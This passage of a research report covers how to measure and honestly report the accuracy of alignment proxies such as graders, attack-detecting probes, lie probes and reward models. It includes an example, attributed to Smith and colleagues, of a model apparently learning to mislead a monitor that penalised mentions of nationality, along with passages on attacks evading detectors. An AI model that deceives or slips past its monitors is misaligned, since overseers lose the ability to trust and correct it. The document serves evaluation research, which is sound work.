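In the second column, the Rogan–Gladen interval runs from 6% to 19% and does not include the true rate. Most of the improvement comes from labelling the right outputs, and the grader adds some precision if it is accurate enough. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. None was accurate enough for the Rogan–Gladen estimate to beat the same number of human labels used alone, though one grader was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

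Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many human ratings such a design needs. The grader marks all N outputs, and people rate n of them, chosen with known probabilities. If R² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the grader's marks predict, the result is as precise as n* human ratings when

N/n* = 1 + (N/n − 1)(1 − R²)

With an R² of 0.70 and 2,000 graded outputs, 65 human ratings give the same precision as 200 human ratings alone. Grading more outputs can't reduce the number of human ratings needed below 60. If R² turns out to be 0.50 in use, the 65 ratings are only as precise as about 126 ratings alone, but the estimate remains unbiased because the sampling probabilities are still known.

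Outputs need not all have the same chance of being selected for labelling. Labelling more of them where the grader is weak saves some work, but at most 13% in the cases Kim studied. Unequal sampling matters more when true cases are rare. In the detector example, a random sample of 1,000 prompts would contain only about one malicious prompt, so it makes sense to label a larger share of the prompts that trigger alerts than of the rest, and to weight each label by one divided by its prompt's chance of selection.

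The operator also has to label some unflagged prompts to estimate how many attacks the detector misses. The 98,911 unflagged prompts include ten malicious ones, but a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. Finding none would still be compatible with about 300 missed attacks, and so with a recall as low as 23%. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold helps if the missed attacks have fairly high scores. Otherwise the operator has to plant known attacks in the traffic, and the measured recall then applies only to attacks like those.

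Labelers should not see the proxy's verdict. The labeling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed it, and the study was too small to rule out an influence on the labels, with only a 35% chance of detecting a ten-point effect. A correction based on human labels also carries over any flaws in them. Guerdan and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference usually relies on labels that force one answer per item, so it can't correct for items where two answers are reasonable.

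### Results for each group

An average can look acceptable even when a proxy is useless for one group of inputs. Before it was trained on long prompts, the Gemini attention probe had a weighted test error of 3.53%, slightly better than the 3.71% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, partly because the weighting counts false alarms heavily. That weighting suits the decision, but an attacker who knows the probe is weak on long prompts will send them.

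The groups should come from the list in step 2, and each should have enough labels to give a useful estimate of accuracy. Twenty labels give a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The average should weight each group by its share of cases in actual use, not its share of the test set.

When the purpose is to compare models, each model is a group and needs its own labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used Mistral Large to grade two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but it was 12.7 points behind in the raw grades. After a Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models, it was 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49.

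The grader barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. The formula divides by this quantity, so when it is near zero, a small error in it can greatly change the result. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim when a grader is this poor, instead of looking for a correction that gives a better-looking answer.

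### When no true labels exist

Sometimes nobody can label the cases that matter most. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this is true of strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. They discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications under a reward that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to mislead the monitor, or training may only have given it a habit of writing this way, and the summaries alone don't show which.

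Researchers who lack examples of strategic lies can test a detector on substitutes. Smith and colleagues think several of these are worthwhile but not sufficient. Labeling statements as knowingly false avoids judging the model's intent but still requires judging what it believes. They think labels based on a model's written reasoning work for current models but may not work for future ones. Fine-tuning a model to deceive doesn't make its beliefs or motives easier to establish. A detector that works on simple lies might also work on strategic ones, but confirming this would require the missing examples.

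Experiments can make some labels more credible. If a model misleads people only when the context suggests they will believe it, deliberate deception explains the behavior better than habit does. Testers can also make changes whose effect on the label is known, as with the typing errors, and check whether the proxy responds correctly.

If testers have unlabelled cases from the intended use, they can at least measure how those cases differ from the test cases. Sperrin and colleagues call this difference a validation gap and suggest reweighting the test results to match the use. For example, if a probe is wrong on 10% of short prompts and 40% of long ones, its error is 11.5% on a test set with 5% long prompts and 22% on traffic with 40% long prompts. Reweighting assumes that the probe does equally well on long prompts in both places, and it can't account for kinds of prompt that the test set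 lacks.

When experts can label a few cases, *Failing Loudly* (2018) suggests starting with those that look least like the fitting data. High accuracy on these cases is reassuring, but it doesn't estimate average accuracy, because they were chosen for being unusual. If no labels are possible, reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single corrected rate. For example, if 20% of outputs are flagged, sensitivity is 90%, and specificity is between 82% and 95%, the true rate is between 3% and 18%.

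A low number of flags doesn't show that true cases are rare. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that flagged nothing in one batch of conversations with agents that handle transactions, although it had caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. The Rogan–Gladen formula can't recover a positive rate from zero flags. If the grader had an independent 20% chance of catching every failure, zero flags in 1,000 conversations would still suggest a failure rate of at most about 1.5%. But the grader may miss some kinds of failure entirely, and then zero flags set no limit on how common those are.

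Without true labels for data from the intended use, a developer cannot claim to know the proxy's accuracy in that use, its false-alarm rate or how common the target is. The developer can still make a narrower claim, for example that a probe separates instructed lies from honest answers on three named datasets and that its accuracy on strategic deception is unknown.

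## Reporting rules that would expose inflated scores

A developer who has run a good test still has to report clearly what the score measures. Researchers in medicine and other sciences have written rules for such reports, and many of these rules suit proxy models with little change.

### Existing rules

Medical researchers distinguish three kinds of performance. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) defines apparent performance as performance on the data used to develop a model. Internal validation splits or resamples that dataset, and external validation uses data from participants who played no part in development. These roughly match steps 1, 3 and 4 of the five-step scale. The word "validation" is ambiguous on its own, because machine learning researchers often use it for the data that help to tune a model, so their "validation accuracy" may be a step 2 score.

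PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging whether a reported performance is likely to be biased. Its companion, *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), is a 27-item checklist of what to report about a clinical prediction model. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) offers 32 items for research in any field that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019, are short documents that developers publish alongside a model. Li and colleagues propose MedJUDGE, a framework for automated graders in healthcare. Weon and Kang make three requests of anyone who validates a score against an easily computed label.

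| Rule | Data separation | Outside validation |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | How the authors divided the data, and every step of model building, including tuning | Any differences between the development and evaluation data, but no obligation to run an outside test |
| PROBAST+AI | Whether the study went beyond apparent performance, avoided leakage and repeated every development step when resampling | A separate rating of how well the data match the reader's intended use |
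| REFORMS | Evidence that modelling used only the training data, and how the authors handled duplicates | Evidence that the findings extend to other data, and contexts where the authors expect them to fail |
| Model cards | A description of the training and evaluation data | Results for separate groups, but no obligation to run an outside test |
| MedJUDGE | Held-out expert labels for fine-tuned graders and for riskier uses | Experts from one site for low-risk uses and from several institutions for high-risk ones |
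| Weon and Kang | The stretch of text from which the authors computed each label | Agreement with the property of interest, and release of the model outputs |

TRIPOD+AI's item on differences between datasets would help most in checking claims that a test is out-of-distribution. To satisfy it fully, the VR-Thinker paper would have had to list the video generators and annotation guidelines behind both the training data and the benchmark. Readers could then have seen the overlap without consulting other papers. But TRIPOD+AI covers only reporting, so a paper can follow it in full and still have no outside test.

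PROBAST+AI includes a question on whether resampling repeated every step of model development. If a team picks a probe's layer using all the data and then cross-validates only the weights, the answer is no. But an assessor may give a model with only internal validation a low risk of bias if the dataset was large and nothing else raises concern. Fomin's cross-validated AUROC of 0.996, from 105,000 prompts, might qualify. The assessor would then have to notice, when rating applicability separately, that new attacks will come from other sources.

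*REFORMS* starts with the population a claim is about and requires authors to explain why the evaluation data are representative of it. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an earlier checklist for the machine learning conference NeurIPS has no such question, because papers there often aim only to improve performance on a benchmark. The omission matters for alignment papers, which appear at the same conferences but often make claims about how a probe or grader will behave beyond the benchmark.

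MedJUDGE sets stricter requirements where a wrong grade could do more harm, but every grader has to pass three basic tests. Reordering the material or changing the rating scale should alter scores by less than 5%, and the correlation between scores and response length should stay below 0.2. Li and colleagues call these limits starting points that still need testing on clinical tasks. They also want studies to report how well experts agree with one another before reporting how well the grader agrees with them. Studies should keep adding experts until each new one changes the agreement by less than 0.05. After deployment, the operator should rerun a fixed set of cases with known answers. None of the 49 medical studies in their review had checked whether a grader's performance stayed stable.

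The framework requires held-out labels after fine-tuning and in the error audit for moderate- and high-risk uses. A research team that only rewrites a grader's prompt might therefore not need any, even though repeated rewriting can also overfit the grader.

To test how far existing public releases would support their audit, Weon and Kang assembled eleven cases from eight releases and one published method. The audit needs a label that someone can recompute from text the score did not use, and only three cases had one. In the other eight, either the score covered the complete response or the release left out some of the candidates. Two of the three usable cases passed without a warning, so released outputs can support a score as well as discredit it. The third had too many responses with no text beyond what the score used.

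### Evidence that checklists change practice

The most encouraging figures come from NeurIPS. Kapoor and colleagues report that around half of the papers submitted in 2018 included the code and data needed to reproduce their results. In 2019 the conference introduced a checklist that recommended but did not require these materials, and the share rose to over 75%. There was no comparison group, so some of the rise may reflect a wider trend towards sharing code. The figures also measure only whether papers included the materials, and a paper with complete code can still report an inflated score.

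The record in medicine is more mixed. Kapoor and colleagues cite reviews of clinical trials and preclinical research in which checklists were associated with better reporting. But Collins and colleagues cite many reviews which found that studies of prediction models still omit key details, even though the original TRIPOD checklist appeared in 2015. *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods* found the same problem in cancer research. In *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, the reviewers used the older version of PROBAST because a full rating with the new one would mostly have recorded missing information. The missing details included tuning, thresholds and safeguards against leakage, which a reader needs to place a score on the five-step scale. Many of the studies were older than the new version, so their omissions don't show that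 it failed.

It is too early to judge TRIPOD+AI itself. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (de Kanter, Kaul and colleagues), which provides a system for scoring how closely papers follow the guideline, was published only in December 2025. All of this evidence is also about how complete reports are. Nobody seems to have measured whether a checklist brings reported accuracy closer to the accuracy people later get in use.

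Kapoor and colleagues describe a study of 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had offered to share their data on request. When the researchers asked for the data, they did not receive it for 1,669 of the papers (93%). A rule about releasing outputs should therefore require release at publication rather than accept a promise to share them later.

### Seven disclosures for alignment proxies

Most of the existing items concern patients, hospitals or scientific populations. A shorter list would cover what readers most need to know about a proxy model:

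1. The fitting, scoring and use distributions, including who or what produced the prompts, responses and labels in each.
2. Everything the researchers chose using the scored data, such as a layer, prompt or checkpoint, and how many alternatives they tried.
3. The in-sample, same-distribution and shifted scores side by side, with "not measured" wherever there is none.
4. The result for each source or other relevant group, with its size and its share of positive cases.
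5. The threshold, and the data used to set it.
6. The score of a trivial baseline, such as one that uses only word counts, response length or the dataset of origin.
7. The proxy's output for every scored example, with the input, the label and the source.

The option to report "not measured" is important because it lets a team with no shifted test publish honestly. Without it, readers can't tell whether a missing score means the team didn't run the test or didn't report the result.

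### The disclosures against six failures

Six failures from earlier sections show what these disclosures would have achieved:

- Surrogate: Burger's surrogate had a skill of 0.742 overall but 0.258 close to the case it was explaining.
- Attack probe: Fomin's probe had an AUROC of 0.996 on random splits and 0.912 on datasets left out of training.
- Lie probe: the "did you lie?" probe had an AUROC of 0.901 when true and false role-play replies followed different prompts, but 0.328 when both followed the same character prompt.
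- Reward model: the reward model with the highest score on RewardBench 2 in the PPO experiment barely improved the language model.
- Grader: DeepSeek's kappa with human labels was 0.555 on the responses used to revise its prompt and 0.350 on new ones.
- Text score: Weon and Kang's 50-character score had an AUROC of 0.697 against an easily computed label and 0.513 against correctness.

In the table, "exposed" means that an honest disclosure would have let a reader see the failure, if necessary by reanalysing the released outputs. "Hinted" means that the disclosure would have given the reader a reason to ask for another test. The verdicts and costs are judgments, made on the assumption that the shifted score comes from an ordinary new dataset.

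| Disclosure | Surrogate | Attack probe | Lie probe | Reward model | Grader | Text score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three distributions | Hinted | Hinted | Hinted | Hinted | Missed | Missed | A paragraph |
| Choices made on the scored data | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Hinted | Missed | A log kept during the work |
| Three scores side by side | Missed | Exposed | Missed | Missed | Exposed | Missed | A new labelled source, often the largest expense |
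| Results per source or group | Exposed | Hinted | Hinted | Missed | Missed | Missed | A table, and enough labels in each group |
| Threshold and its origin | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | A sentence |
| Trivial baseline | Missed | Hinted | Hinted | Missed | Missed | Missed | A few hours |
| Per-example outputs | Exposed | Hinted | Hinted | Missed | Missed | Exposed | Storage, and a check for private or dangerous text |

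Together, the seven disclosures would have exposed four of the six failures. Grouping the surrogate's results by distance from the case reveals its weakness, which testing on fresh inputs from the same generator would have missed. Comparing the grader's two kappas reveals its drop. Describing the distributions would not have revealed that drop, since all the responses came from the same source.

These rules would probably not have exposed the problems with the lie probe and the reward model. The lie probe scores a respectable 0.901 on a new role-play dataset with separate prompts. The best warning is that a trivial baseline that only detects which prompt came before the reply would score a perfect 1.0 on that dataset. This shows that a shortcut is available, but only a test with a shared prompt or a reversed cue can show whether the probe uses it. The reward model's RewardBench 2 score was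 already measured under distribution shift, on new prompts, and the problem could be found only by running the reinforcement learning. Describing the use distribution would at least have shown that the reward model and the language model had different base models, a feature of the combinations that did badly.

Disclosing the threshold would not have exposed any of the six inflated scores, because none of them depends on a threshold. The rule is still worth keeping because one sentence about how the threshold was chosen could have revealed the error that other researchers later found in the released code for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' lie probe.

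For the text score, releasing the outputs exposes the failure only if someone reads the complete responses and relabels them. Two disclosures that Weon and Kang request would have been quicker. Stating that the score and the label both came from the same 50 characters would have hinted at the failure, and reporting the score's AUROC against correctness would have exposed it. Authors should include both whenever a simple rule or another model supplied the labels.

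### A completed example

Fomin's probe for malicious prompts makes a good example because the paper is unusually candid about how its scores depend on the test data. This is what the disclosures would look like for the version that uses Llama-3.1-8B:

| Disclosure | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fitting distribution | 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, 47% of them malicious |
| Scoring distributions | Random fifths of the same prompts; official test splits of six of the datasets; each of 17 datasets in turn, left out of training (after merging two related ones) |
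| Use distribution | Messages, emails, documents and tool outputs that AI agents process, including attacks from new sources |
| Choices made on the scored data | Layer and token position: seven combinations averaged 71.6% to 82.3% on left-out datasets, and the main results use one that scored 81.8% |
| In-sample score | Not in the comparison of test methods |
| Same-distribution score | AUROC 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.997 on the official test splits |
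| Shifted score | AUROC 0.912, pooled over the left-out datasets |
| Results per source | Accuracy from 42.8% (HarmBench) to 99.6% (Dolly) when left out; 11 of the 17 datasets contain only one class |
| Threshold | 0.5 for every dataset |
| Trivial baseline | AUROC of about 0.97 on random splits for a classifier that uses only the dataset of origin, as calculated from the dataset sizes; no useful information about a dataset left out of training |
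| Per-example outputs | Evaluation code is public; a full disclosure would add each prompt's score, label and dataset |

Fomin presents the chosen layer as a default because it is the model's last layer and earlier probe studies often used it. This choice is therefore unlikely to have inflated the average, but an operator should still check it on new data.

The table also makes it easier to report results honestly in the abstract, which could give the score on shifted data first, then the same-distribution score and the range of accuracy across datasets. The separate TRIPOD+AI checklist for abstracts includes data sources and performance estimates with confidence intervals, but no item explicitly links each estimate to the data behind it. Adding one would be valuable for proxies.

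Most of these entries needed no new experiment, because Fomin had already run the tests. A paper with only the cross-validated result would have to list the shifted score as "not measured", and readers would then know to treat the 0.996 as a result about these datasets.

### Objections to the disclosures

If papers have to report a shifted score, developers will start to optimise for it. Malik and colleagues suspect this may already have happened with the first version of RewardBench. Replacing test sets regularly slows the problem, as does disclosing how many versions of a proxy the team tried on them. A team can also publish its plan before it sees the results. Weon and Kang did this for one new test case, with the rules of their audit already fixed, and reported the result even though the audit was inconclusive. Even with these measures, any public test set loses value as people use it,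 so someone has to keep paying for new ones.

Authors could also pick an easy shift. If Fomin had reported only the five easiest of the 17 left-out datasets, average accuracy would have been 97.7% instead of 81%. Leaving out every dataset in turn removes most of this freedom, though authors still decide which datasets to collect. Readers can compare the shifted test with the stated use distribution and look at how other models did on both sets of data, as in the SoliReward example. If someone makes these comparisons, an easy shift becomes visible, which is a good reply to this objection.

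Releasing outputs is sometimes harder to justify, because they may contain private conversations or instructions for causing harm, and a deployed probe's scores could help attackers learn what gets past it. Authors can often leave out the text and release only each example's score, label and source. Readers can then recalculate an AUROC, try another threshold or compare sources. But this would not have exposed the text score's failure, because nobody could have relabelled the responses without the text.

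Kapoor and colleagues suggest releasing a synthetic version of sensitive data, as a study of racial bias in a healthcare algorithm did. Outsiders can then run the code, but their results are weaker evidence about accuracy because the synthetic data may not reproduce the rare cases or misleading cues that make a proxy fail. When the text has to stay private, the best option is probably to let independent evaluators inspect it under an agreement that allows them to publish their conclusions. Other readers then have to trust the evaluators, a problem with no complete solution.

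The last objection is that the rules would burden small teams. Four of the seven disclosures take only a few sentences, a log or a few hours of work. For a linear probe, leaving out each of 17 datasets in turn means fitting 17 small classifiers to activations that the team has already stored. New labels take more work. Collecting 200 would take almost seven hours at two minutes each, and would give an accuracy near 80% a margin of error of about 5.5 points. Experts on weapons or medicine would need longer and cost far more. Helping others to reproduce results can also take a long time. Kapoor and colleagues describe two journal editors who spent 13 months trying to reproduce the results of 12 papers and succeeded with seven.

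The best reply is to scale the requirements with the stakes, as MedJUDGE does. A grader that helps a student explore an idea could have several results reported as "not measured", while a probe that blocks users' accounts should have a score under distribution shift and results for each group. This still favours large developers, who can afford more tests and therefore make stronger claims. Shared public test sets would reduce that advantage, although developers would then optimise for those too.
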